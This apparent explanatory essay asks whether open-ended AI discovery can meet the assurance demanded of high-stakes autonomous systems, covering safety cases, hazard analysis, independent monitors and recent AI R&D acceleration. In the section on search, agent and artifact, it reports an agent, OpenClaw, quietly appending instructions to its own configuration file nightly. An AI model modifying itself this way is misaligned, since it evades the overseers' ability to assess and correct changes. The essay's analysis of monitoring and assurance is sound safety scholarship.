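# Whether open-ended discovery is compatible with the assurance required of high-stakes autonomous AI

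## What open-ended discovery is and what assurance demands

Open-ended discovery is a process that keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. Biological evolution is the usual example, and human science and technology are another. Researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, have tried to reproduce it on computers since the early 1990s, and machine-learning researchers have more recently begun trying too. In engineering, assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Airliners and nuclear reactors need it, and so would an AI system that acts without a person approving each step, wherever a mistake could kill someone or do large or lasting damage. Open-ended discovery and assurance seem to conflict, because it is hard to show in advance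 that a system is safe when it is meant to produce surprises.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, illustrates open-endedness with a program that never stops designing aircraft. Suppose the early designs look like ordinary airliners, a later one has no tail, and a much later one changes shape in flight. Before any of them carried passengers, an aviation authority would want to know which design it was looking at, who would fly it and in what weather, what could go wrong and how often, and why anyone should believe the answers. It might get those answers for one design. It would be harder to get them for every design the program will ever produce, or for an aircraft that carries the program on board and keeps redesigning its own controls.

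### A definition of open-endedness

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness relative to an observer, the person or model that tries to predict what the system will produce. Anything the system produces is an artifact: an aircraft design, a proof, a molecule, a trained game-playing policy. Call the artifacts $X_1, X_2, \dots$ in order of appearance. An observer who has seen the first $t$ of them predicts some later one, $X_T$, and a loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how far off the prediction was. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance in the system's output. The sequence is novel if

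$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment $t$ and pick any later artifact. Somewhere further on there is an artifact that this frozen observer will find harder still to predict. The sequence is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

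so that an observer who has seen more of the history always predicts a given artifact better than one who has seen less. A system is open-ended for an observer if and only if its artifacts are both novel and learnable. An engineer who stopped following the aircraft program after design 100 will predict design 5,000 badly and some later design worse. A colleague who kept up until design 4,990 will do better on design 5,000.

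Either novelty or learnability alone would admit systems that nobody would call creative. A television showing uniform random static is learnable but not novel. An observer's model of it gets closer and closer to the uniform distribution, and after that, although she still cannot guess the next frame pixel by pixel, no later frame is any harder to predict than this one. If someone keeps switching the set to a new, arbitrary distribution of noise, each switch may bring novelty, but the sequence is not learnable, because the past channels carry no information about the next one and watching for longer does not help.

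Whether the aircraft designs are novel and learnable depends on the observer. A mouse might find them novel but could never grasp the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering would find them both novel and learnable. A superintelligent alien would understand them all and find none of them new. For assurance, the relevant observer is whoever has to vouch for the aircraft. An authority that knew as much as the alien could vouch for designs it had not yet seen, but one that understood as little as the mouse could not vouch even for a design it had examined.

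The definition is also weaker than it sounds. It requires some later artifact to be harder to predict but sets no minimum for how much harder, so a sequence whose added surprise shrinks toward zero can still pass. The loss function also covers only the features the observer has chosen to learn about. A wing design, for example, could have a very surprising shape but stall in an ordinary way. And a system can satisfy both conditions while leaving large parts of a problem unexplored. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught board-game program. Other researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of it and that amateurs can learn.

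The formulas cover unlimited time, but no machine runs forever, so the definition includes a time horizon $\tau$. A system is finitely open-ended if both conditions hold for all $t$ and $T$ below $\tau$. The standard example is AdA, an agent described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained it in a simulated three-dimensional world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. The team drew pools of up to 25 billion tasks from that space, and an automated curriculum kept selecting tasks at the limit of the agent's ability. Someone watching successive saved versions of AdA would see new skills appear in an order that made sense. Hughes and colleagues put AdA's horizon at about one month of training, after which they say novelty starts to plateau because the task space's richness and the network's size are limited.

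That month is a rough estimate. The Adaptive Agents Team measured performance on tasks rather than observers' surprise, and reported that gains in its scaling experiments had slowed but training had not converged. The plateau still matters to an assessor, because a search that exhausts its space produces a finite catalogue, perhaps an enormous one, and the assessor can in principle wait for the search to finish.

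*ROTATE* (2025) presents a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates and argues that it meets both of the definition's conditions. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated communities of language-model agents, repeats a complaint from the artificial-life literature that most definitions require researchers to specify in advance which dimensions they will examine, while open-ended systems generate novelty along dimensions that nobody can fully anticipate. The complaint seems to apply to this definition, since the observer must choose the loss function without any knowledge of the system. Safety engineers face a similar problem when they list what might go wrong.

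A newer objection is that the definition leaves out progress. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, point out that an agent could go on producing novel and learnable policies without getting better at anything. Their alternative starts from the "bit-equivalent" of a level of reward $\rho$, the least information about the environment that an agent needs in order to choose an action with that expected reward:

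$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} I(\theta;A).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, $\bar r_\theta(A)$ for the average reward of action $A$, and $I$ for the information that the choice of action carries about $\theta$. An environment is open-ended if some agent's average bit-equivalent can grow in proportion to time. It cannot do so when the agent chooses among a fixed number of slot machines, because naming the best machine never takes more information than the logarithm of their number. So far the definition covers only bandits, which are problems in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward. It is mainly relevant to whether open-endedness leads to greater ability. The older definition is more useful for assurance, because whether anyone can vouch for an open-ended system depends on the system's unpredictability.

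### What assurance demands

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes for an AI audience how engineers of critical systems work. A hazard is a circumstance that could lead to harm, such as an aircraft pitching its nose down without a command. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Hazard analysis, the search for hazards, must consider the system together with its surroundings, including the crew, the weather and the sensors that may fail. From the hazards, engineers derive safety requirements, which limit how often a failure may happen and may demand backup layers so that no single fault can cause a catastrophe. They then check that the requirements address all the hazards (validation) and that the system as built meets the requirements (verification). The process is iterative because safeguards can introduce new hazards. For example,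 a fire-suppression system added to the electronics bay can itself fail.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of verification. They trace all the failures to validation, and ultimately to mistakes about the environment, the hazards or the requirements. Their example is the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes involving MCAS, an automatic control function whose developers had not dealt with the likelihood and dangers of a fault in one angle-of-attack sensor. So conventional assurance tends to fail where people did not foresee or take seriously what could go wrong, even for aircraft that resemble their predecessors. A program that invents unfamiliar kinds of aircraft makes validation, already the weakest step, harder.

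The worse a failure would be, the rarer it has to be. A fault that dims the cabin lights may happen now and then, but the worst failures should not occur in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. The usual numerical target for these is a probability below $10^{-9}$ per hour, or less than one failure in a billion flight hours, which is far more than any test programme can fly. Where to set the limit is partly a political question. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a judgment that people find death by autonomous vehicle a hundred times less tolerable than death in an accident caused by a human driver.

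Assessors also need to state, as a number, how confident they are that a failure rate is right. Someone who is 95 percent confident should expect to be wrong one time in twenty. A claimed failure rate of $10^{-9}$ gives little assurance if the evidence for it is weak. The confidence engineers need also differs by orders of magnitude between everyday systems and dangerous ones.

Engineers bring all this together in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organized argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. The case sets out objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The developer writes it, a reviewer checks it, and a decision-maker such as a regulator or company board decides. Everyone starts by presuming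 that the system is unsafe. In the paper's sketch of a case for a large AI model, the risk is unacceptable if the model has a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. The case in the sketch expires once later improvements to the model use up a stated margin, and the developer must then prepare a new one.

Critics say that safety cases create a false sense of security because a good one is so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do.

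Certification is the final, formal step, in which an authority accepts that a product meets a standard. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers, and it considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane. It could therefore certify a particular aircraft designed by the endless design program, for particular conditions of use, but not the program itself.

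### The apparent conflict

The worry about open-ended AI can now take the form of an argument.

1. High-stakes autonomous use of a system requires justified confidence, before deployment, that the system will not cause unacceptable harm.
2. Such confidence requires assessors to foresee what the system will produce, at least in the respects that bear on harm.
3. If a system is open-ended for its assessors, then whenever they stop and make their assessment, some later artifacts will be harder for them to predict than any given earlier one.
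4. This unpredictability extends to the respects that bear on harm.
5. Therefore assessors cannot have the required confidence in an open-ended system, and nobody should put one to high-stakes autonomous use.

The claim about prediction follows from the definition when the assessors are the observer, and advocates of open-endedness do not dispute it. Hughes and colleagues write that open-ended systems are "increasingly unpredictable by design". The demand for confidence before deployment follows from the meaning of assurance. The argument therefore depends on the two premises about foresight and harm, and neither is obvious. Engineers sometimes bound what a system can do without predicting what it will do, as when an independent monitor shuts down a reactor whose temperature leaves a permitted range. Surprise also need not be dangerous, since a program that produces endless new theorems may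 keep surprising mathematicians without putting anyone at risk.

The most explicit attempt to connect novelty with harm comes from Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. They take over the definition above and add a function $h$ that gives the harm an artifact would do. With $M_t$ for what the observer knows at time $t$, the estimated risk of a later artifact is

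$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t],$$

and the artifact is acceptably safe if this stays at or below a threshold $\epsilon$. Certification fails over time if an artifact at $t'$ falls within the threshold while a still later one, at $t^*$, exceeds it. On this view safety is a property that assessors have to track along the whole sequence and cannot settle once at deployment.

This formula is helpful, but it does not establish the link between novelty and harm. The function $h$ is not part of the definition of open-endedness, and neither novelty nor learnability implies that it rises. Sheth and colleagues make the same point about a parallel formula for alignment with human values, which they say does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. Oddly, both risk estimates use the knowledge available at $t$, so an assessor at $t$ could already see that the later artifact was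 too risky and stop in time. The formula does not describe the more worrying case, in which the estimate looks fine but is wrong because the observer's model predicts distant artifacts poorly. That is surely the case people have in mind when they object to unpredictable systems.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody yet understands in detail how machine-learned components work, so assessors have to rely on black-box testing, which leaves them with very low confidence. This problem does not depend on open-endedness, since it also applies to a model trained once on a fixed dataset, which Hughes and colleagues do not count as open-ended. Open-endedness adds to the difficulty because what must be assessed keeps changing.

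People have taken three positions in this argument. The first is that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, so people who want such AI will have to learn to make open-ended systems safe. The second is that a system whose outputs nobody can forecast should not be used in critical applications. The third is that open-ended search is acceptable as long as its operators confine it and a separate check decides which results anyone may use.

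Someone could hold both that superhuman AI must be open-ended and that systems that cannot be forecast must stay out of critical use, but this would mean keeping superhuman AI out of critical work altogether. Sheth and colleagues come close to the restrictive position but do not hold it strictly. They say they are concerned about unconstrained deployment where failures could be severe or irreversible, and they list sandboxing (running a system in an isolated environment) among the ways to reduce the risk.

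### Search, agent and artifact

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "open-ended system" to mean different things. It can mean a search process that generates candidates, like the aircraft program running on a server and filling a disk with drawings. POET, for example, evolves simulated terrains together with the agents that cross them. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask whether anyone can constrain such a search so that its products are safe. They leave the question open. Small changes early in a search can have large, untraceable effects later, but there may also be regularities that designers could exploit.

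The phrase can also mean an agent that is open-ended while in service. The artifacts are then the agent's own successive skills and actions, and each takes effect as soon as it appears. The aviation equivalent is a flight computer that keeps inventing new ways to fly with passengers on board. Hughes and colleagues warn that the danger grows when an open-ended system acts immediately on its environment. Nobody can then inspect an invention before it has consequences. Sheth and colleagues relay a report that OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, scheduled a nightly job that appended new instructions to its own configuration file, and that people noticed the change in its behavior only two weeks later. The report is second-hand and OpenClaw is hardly open-ended in the formal sense, but the case is a faint precursor because the agent changed in service without anyone assessing the change.

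The last case is a fixed artifact that came out of an open-ended search, such as a finished aircraft design. However surprising its discovery was, engineers can analyze it, load it until it breaks and fly it with test pilots, as they would a design by a human. Whether the available tests are good enough for a very strange design is a separate question. The novelty condition concerns future artifacts and implies nothing about one that already exists. The numbered argument therefore applies most directly to the open-ended agent in service. It applies to the search only if results leave the search unchecked, and it does not by itself give a reason to reject the fixed artifact.

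The distinction is less clear when the artifact is itself an agent. Open-ended training produced AdA, whose network weights no longer change at test time. Yet on more than 80 percent of the single-agent test tasks, AdA does better with more attempts, because it retains information from earlier attempts until the episode ends. A system whose parameters and code are frozen after assessment may therefore still behave differently on the fifth attempt than on the first. An assessor who wants a fixed system would have to limit its memory as well.

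Agents that learn can also end up with aims that differ from those of the search that produced them. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish the explicit incentives of a search from the incentives of its agents. Their example is evolution, which rewarded survival and reproduction but produced people who use birth control. An assessor therefore can't learn what an agent will pursue by reading the rules of the search, and has to examine the agent itself.

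## The case that superhuman AI must be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI must be open-ended. If they are right, developers cannot avoid the conflict between discovery and assurance by building a superhuman system that isn't open-ended. They define a superhuman AI as one that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. Humans invent by making guesses, testing them against evidence, and building new guesses on the ones that survive, so a system that outdoes humans must be able to do this too. It could not learn to do so efficiently from a dataset collected in advance, because the skill consists of responding to its own latest results. The system therefore has to generate its own discoveries and learn from them, and it will be open-ended if those discoveries stay both new and learnable.

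### Superhuman ability and endless novelty

Being superhuman at a wide range of tasks does not imply endless invention. A hypothetical system that translated, diagnosed, played chess and proved textbook theorems better than anyone alive, all by cycling through a fixed repertoire of methods, would be superhuman at a wide range of tasks but would fail the novelty condition. For an observer whose knowledge is frozen, some item in the repertoire is the hardest to predict, and nothing later can be harder. Hughes and colleagues could answer that humans also do original science, so a system incapable of it is not superhuman in the sense they care about. That seems fair, but the conclusion then depends partly on how one defines "superhuman".

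Even if science is on the list, a superhuman system need not produce novelty forever. To outdo a mathematician who publishes for fifty years, it has to keep producing new mathematics for longer than that, and to outdo human science as a whole it would have to keep going for longer than science has, but both periods are finite. Hughes and colleagues themselves describe a reader who works through increasingly complex Wikipedia articles. New articles keep surprising her, and the earlier ones help her with the later ones, so a fixed body of text is open-ended for her until her memory is full. Once she has forgotten what a derivative is, the article on the chain rule gets harder again. They accept that today's language models may look open-ended to people for the same reason.

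This objection matters less for assurance than for the theory. An assessor could wait out AdA's month of novelty, but not eighty years of it. The argument requires only that the novelty outlast the people who must vouch for the system, and a machine that did original science better than humans would very probably produce novelty for that long.

Hughes and colleagues claim that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, and that the fastest path to one is an open-ended process of experimentation. The second claim could be true even if the first is false. Developers might use an open-ended search to produce a very capable system, then stop the search and freeze the result. The frozen system would be a worse scientist than one that kept learning, but assessors would have a fixed system to examine.

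### Stepping stones

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who work on evolutionary algorithms, make an influential argument that discovery needs a process that finds its own direction, rather than a well-chosen goal and a strong optimizer. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), they argue that the steps towards an ambitious goal usually do not resemble the goal. The engineers who developed vacuum tubes were not trying to build computers, yet the first electronic computers needed vacuum tubes. A patron who funded only work that looked like computing would not have funded vacuum tubes.

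The same thing happened in an earlier experiment, in which Lehman and Stanley put simulated robots in a maze with dead ends close to the exit. When they rewarded robots for getting near the exit, the search kept running into the dead ends. It found the way out far more often when they rewarded robots only for ending up somewhere new. Stanley and Lehman accept modest goals when the way to reach them is already clear. For ambitious goals, they advise collecting whatever is new and interesting and seeing where it leads.

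POET, which Lehman and Stanley built with Rui Wang and Jeff Clune in 2019, tests this idea on two-legged walkers in a simulated two-dimensional world. It begins with an easy obstacle course and a walker that trains on it. From time to time, the program copies a course with small random changes, such as a wider gap, a taller stump or rougher ground, and keeps the new course if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. Each course has its own walker, but the program regularly tests walkers on other courses too. If one does better than the course's current walker, a copy of it takes that walker's place. In one case, a walker had settled into shuffling along on one knee on flat ground, where nothing pushed it to stand. A copy was moved to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. When its descendant was moved back to the flat course, it did better than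 the walker that shuffled.

The researchers then trained new walkers from scratch on hard courses that POET had solved, and the new walkers failed. Some learned to stop in front of an obstacle because falling carried a larger penalty than standing still. A curriculum that steadily raised the difficulty towards that of a chosen course also failed on the hardest courses.

Hughes and colleagues describe such courses as impossible to solve by direct optimization, but the experiment shows only that certain optimizers failed with a certain amount of training. A better optimizer might succeed. Applying the result to science also relies on an analogy, since a program can easily measure how far a walker gets but cannot measure the quality of a theory in the same way. Hughes and colleagues also point out that POET will plateau once its agents can cross every terrain that its course settings can describe.

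Clune turned the idea into a strategy for building general AI in a 2019 paper on AI-generating algorithms. He argues that most researchers look for the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and hope that someone will later fit them together. He proposes using search to automate the whole process, with algorithms designing the learner's architecture, its learning rule and the environments in which it learns. POET is an early attempt at generating the environments. Clune cites Darwinian evolution, a simple process that produced human minds, as proof that the approach can work.

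But evolution took billions of years across a whole planet, and nobody knows how much of that process a computer can skip. So far, training on human text has been the fastest way to produce general ability, and by 2022 Clune himself was arguing that AI would go farther if it built on giant human datasets. Hughes and colleagues propose combining the two approaches by having a language model suggest variations on existing ideas and judge which ones look interesting. This might fix an old weakness of open-ended systems, which struggled to keep producing new things that people cared about.

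### Fixed data and the predicted plateau

Hughes and colleagues concede that whatever a superhuman AI had learned from would, in hindsight, be a dataset, but they doubt that anyone could efficiently collect it beforehand. People seldom record how they arrived at an invention, so finished papers are a better source for learning results than for learning the process behind them. Staying novel to an audience also requires adapting to what that audience has already seen, which changes with every new artifact.

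A model trained once on fixed data can still be part of a system that changes. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, uses a language model whose parameters stay the same. The model proposes increasingly difficult tasks, writes programs to carry them out, and saves the working programs in a library for later use. Hughes and colleagues accept that a model could in principle recombine ideas indefinitely in this way, provided something outside it checks the results.

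They also expected in 2024 that the gains from scaling up models on passive data alone, meaning material people had already produced, would "soon plateau".

AI progress as a whole has not plateaued since. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks models can complete by the time a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's figures, estimates that this length is growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

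From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR published the findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and the blogger thezvi quotes the conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

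The main estimate, based on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, is that Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other choices of analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without that help.

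Anthropic's employees give much higher figures for themselves. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about twelve times as productive. Either they overestimate the gain, or much of the work they now do faster was not what limited progress.

None of this refutes the 2024 forecast, which was about passive data alone. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes many recent gains, particularly in coding and mathematics, to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts problems, an automatic check marks its answers, and training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. The model learns from its own attempts, as Hughes and colleagues said it would have to. But it does not need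 to decide what is worth discovering, because its developers can supply both the problems and the check. Progress seems to have continued through a method that is neither passive scaling nor open-ended discovery.

It is harder to say whether training on passive data has plateaued. Separate figures for that training and for reinforcement learning would help, and METR saw them, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He may be right, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check whether this training has plateaued.

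METR's estimate also covers only part of discovery. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's caveat that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or language model can grade and not extend to messier ones. Choosing a question and noticing that an approach has failed are messier tasks of this kind, and they make up a large part of open-ended research.

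AI agents did badly in a direct test of these skills. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a study in which agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer research questions taken from two unpublished papers. The agents ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they kept following unpromising ideas and did not fix faults that their own review tools had found. The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers as they would conference submissions, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both. Two papers are a small sample, and Anthropic has since trained stronger models. Still, METR's later work is consistent with this result. METR heard that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people and not yet by working alone, though it saw signs that autonomous work will soon play a larger part.

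The record since 2024 supports the claim that models need to learn from their own attempts. It does not yet show that they need to choose their own direction, because people at Anthropic still choose most of it. A better test would be to give two systems the same budget, let one set its own research agenda while the other follows one written by people, and see which discovers more over a year or two.

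### Recursive Superintelligence

Some proponents of the thesis have founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence (or Recursive), to act on it. The company launched publicly in May 2026 with $650 million from investors. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, runs it, and his co-founders include Clune and Tim Rocktäschel, one of Hughes's co-authors on the 2024 paper. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* quotes the launch announcement, in which the company predicts that the fastest path to superintelligence will be self-improving AI built on "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". Recursive plans to automate AI research first and other sciences afterwards. GV, which co-led the investment and so has a financial interest in the company, describes a system that finds its own limitations, writes its own benchmarks and rewrites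 its own code.

The company published its first results within weeks. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (11 June 2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment, validates the result and uses what it has learned to pick the next experiment. Recursive claims the best results to date on three benchmarks, which measure how good a language model one can train on a fixed budget, how fast one can train a small model, and how efficiently code runs on graphics processors.

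In October Recursive released Flint, a free coding model small enough for a laptop. Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA* (2026) reports that, according to the company, a small team built it in under four months with an internal system called the Eureka Machine. The system started from a design with 35 billion parameters, tried different configurations, and selected one with 40 billion, of which only 2.5 billion are active for each word. It also compressed the model's output layer to 4 bits, which is unusual, and added a training stage to recover the lost accuracy. By Recursive's own measurements, the compressed model scores 0.7 points below the uncompressed one and solves 74.2 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks.

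This is respectable engineering but weak evidence for the open-endedness thesis. Recursive describes a loop that works towards a target objective, and each of its three benchmarks supplies a number to improve. That looks more like the goal-directed search that Stanley and Lehman warned about than like their alternative. The system runs many lines of research at once, so its search may be more open-ended than is apparent from the final scores. To judge that, outsiders would need to see what it tried and whether its best ideas came from work on something else.

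Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is taking a related approach. The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself* reports that the company has set up a laboratory for self-improving AI, which builds on projects such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that writes and tests variants of its own code. According to GV, four Recursive employees wrote the paper on that program with Clune.

### Intelligibility as a minimum specification

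Hughes and colleagues see open-ended discovery as "essential to empower humanity to manage its risks", not as a danger to accept for the sake of progress. They compare it to the way societies develop norms and institutions to govern increasingly capable people. They think some problems with superhuman AI will be impossible to foresee, so people will have to solve them as they come up. They want a joint system of humans and AI that gets safer by adapting to new risks.

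Unforeseen problems plausibly call for inventive solutions. But open-ended systems would themselves cause some of those problems. People can learn from a failure only if they survive it, and nobody has shown that such systems would produce remedies faster than hazards.

According to the same paper, people must be able to understand at least partly why a new artifact matters and to steer the system, and the system must bring unexpected and possibly important results to their attention. The paper calls meeting these conditions a minimum specification for any open-ended system worth building, as necessary for usefulness as for safety. Otherwise, a system exploring all of mathematics might end up producing only obscure theorems. To help people keep up, Hughes and colleagues suggest using AI to explain the inner workings of other AI, or designing systems whose goal is to teach their observers.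 They say that directing a system effectively while keeping it open-ended is an open problem.

Keeping up with AI systems is already difficult. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, although both organizations had extensive private data. The models still worked mostly as assistants.

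Hughes and colleagues also argue from their definition that a system stops being open-ended for humans once they can no longer understand what it produces, because its output is then no longer learnable for them. This is correct but gives no protection, because the system can keep running and having effects.

A superhuman AI whose discoveries no human could follow seems possible. Under the definition, such an AI would not be open-ended for humans, so open-endedness for humans cannot be an essential property of superhuman AI. The thesis might still hold for another observer, such as the AI itself. Hughes and colleagues allow that an AI with a better memory than ours may find its own work open-ended long after we can no longer follow it, so they give priority to human observers where safety is concerned. But if the thesis holds only for such an observer, it gives no reason to expect that people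 will understand superhuman AI. Someone would have to engineer intelligibility separately, which might make the AI less capable.

This matters in practice because of Rocktäschel's plans for Recursive. The Decoder reports that he borrows from the novelist Stanisław Lem the idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for humans to absorb, and that Recursive wants to break through it by fully automating the scientific method. Unless the company also finds a way to help people keep up, the science beyond that barrier would fail the minimum specification that Rocktäschel and his co-authors set in 2024.

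## The case against deploying systems whose outputs no one can forecast

If a system can make discoveries that the people meant to follow them can't understand, a cautious engineer will want to keep it away from anything dangerous. The strictest version of this argument starts from the requirement that a hazard analysis list what a system might do. Nobody can complete that list for an open-ended system, because some later artifact will always be harder to predict than the ones the analyst has considered. Without a finished hazard analysis, nobody can complete the safety case, so the system never qualifies for high-stakes use, however well it has behaved so far.

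Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) comes close to this view. It offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of an AI that is smarter than any human. A person who could predict them could make the same decisions herself, so she would be as smart as the AI, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter than any human. Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be 100 percent safe, but he adds that people can still make it safer because they can predict some things about the systems they design. His conclusion is much weaker than the claim that no such system could ever qualify for use.

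The proof is about exact actions, and safety seldom depends on those. The developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not say what it would play next, but they could predict that it would try to win and be fairly sure that its move would be legal. Yampolskiy himself quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, on how oddly intelligent systems combine unpredictable actions with predictable outcomes. He also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behavior. But an assessor has only one program to judge, and engineers can often prove things about a particular program, especially if they wrote it with proof in mind.

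Deep Blue is a less reassuring example for open-ended systems, though, because its developers could predict the outcome from knowing its goal. Sheth and colleagues point out that a fixed reward gives observers some basis for prediction, since a system trained on it will tend to do whatever earns the reward, and that open-ended systems lack this basis. If a search rewards whatever is new, observers who know the reward can still predict little about where the search will end up. This is probably the best reason to worry more about open-ended systems than about systems that are merely very capable.

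### What hazard analysis has to list

The strict argument is also wrong about hazard analysis. Analysts list the circumstances that could lead to harm, and this list can be much shorter than one of everything a system might do. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes HAZOP, a method in which analysts ask what would happen if an output were late, wrong or absent. For AI, it suggests adding phrases such as "is a lie" and "is offensive". Each phrase covers an unlimited number of outputs, and analysts don't have to foresee any of them individually.

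Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a missed hazard is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Within a day, malicious users had taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft had to shut it down. Nobody could have written out the messages in advance, but Bloomfield and Rushby think Microsoft should have anticipated the hazard.

Nuclear plant designers can't plan for every possible accident, so they choose justified worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami, and design for those. An independent system that shuts down the reactor when it leaves its safe operating region needs only a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and no detailed model of the core.

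These methods work less well as a system's range of functions grows. Bloomfield and Rushby consider hazard analysis feasible for AI that performs a specific function, because the function and its setting suggest what could go wrong. For a general-purpose system, analysts would have to consider every task people might give it and every setting they might use it in. Worst cases are also harder to choose. Analysts can rank tsunamis by height, but they have no comparable scale for finding the worst credible invention. An open-ended agent is even harder to analyze, because it may acquire new functions after the analysis is finished. So part of the strict argument holds. Analysts don't have to list an open-ended system's behavior, but if the system has broad powers to act, they may still be unable to bound its hazards.

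### Why everyday methods are not enough

Gaps in hazard analysis matter more where the standard is higher. Bloomfield and Rushby attach a rough failure rate of $10^{-3}$ to weak assurance, $10^{-6}$ to modest assurance and $10^{-9}$ to strong assurance. They suggest $10^{-12}$ for risks to humanity's existence, although they call all these allocations speculative.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, systems at opposite ends of this scale need different kinds of assessment, not just different levels of care. A pared-down assessment may be enough for a home fridge. For flight controls, engineers need to understand how the system works in enough detail to believe it contains few or no faults. Testing then adds to that belief but cannot replace it. Engineers cannot yet understand machine-learned components this well, and even diligent red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior,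 cannot make up for that.

Bloomfield and Rushby would still accept an AI component that nobody can vouch for in a critical system, provided that a simpler component that engineers can vouch for monitors it. For example, a self-driving car might use machine learning to steer while a conventional emergency-braking system checks for obstacles. The monitor must detect obstacles independently, because if it relies on the main system's perception, it will not brake for a pedestrian the main system has missed. It does not need to predict what the main system will do, so it should work about as well when that system has just developed a new way of changing lanes, as long as the danger is still a collision and the car still has room to stop.

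### Indirect influence over an open-ended search

Bloomfield and Rushby are mostly concerned with limiting the damage from a component after someone has built it. Ecoffet and colleagues explain why it is difficult to go further and set up the search so that it produces only safe things. They consider the explicit incentives that a search rewards, the incentives that its agents end up with, and the designer's ideal objective, which is what the designer hopes to get. That objective normally includes the unstated requirement that nobody gets hurt.

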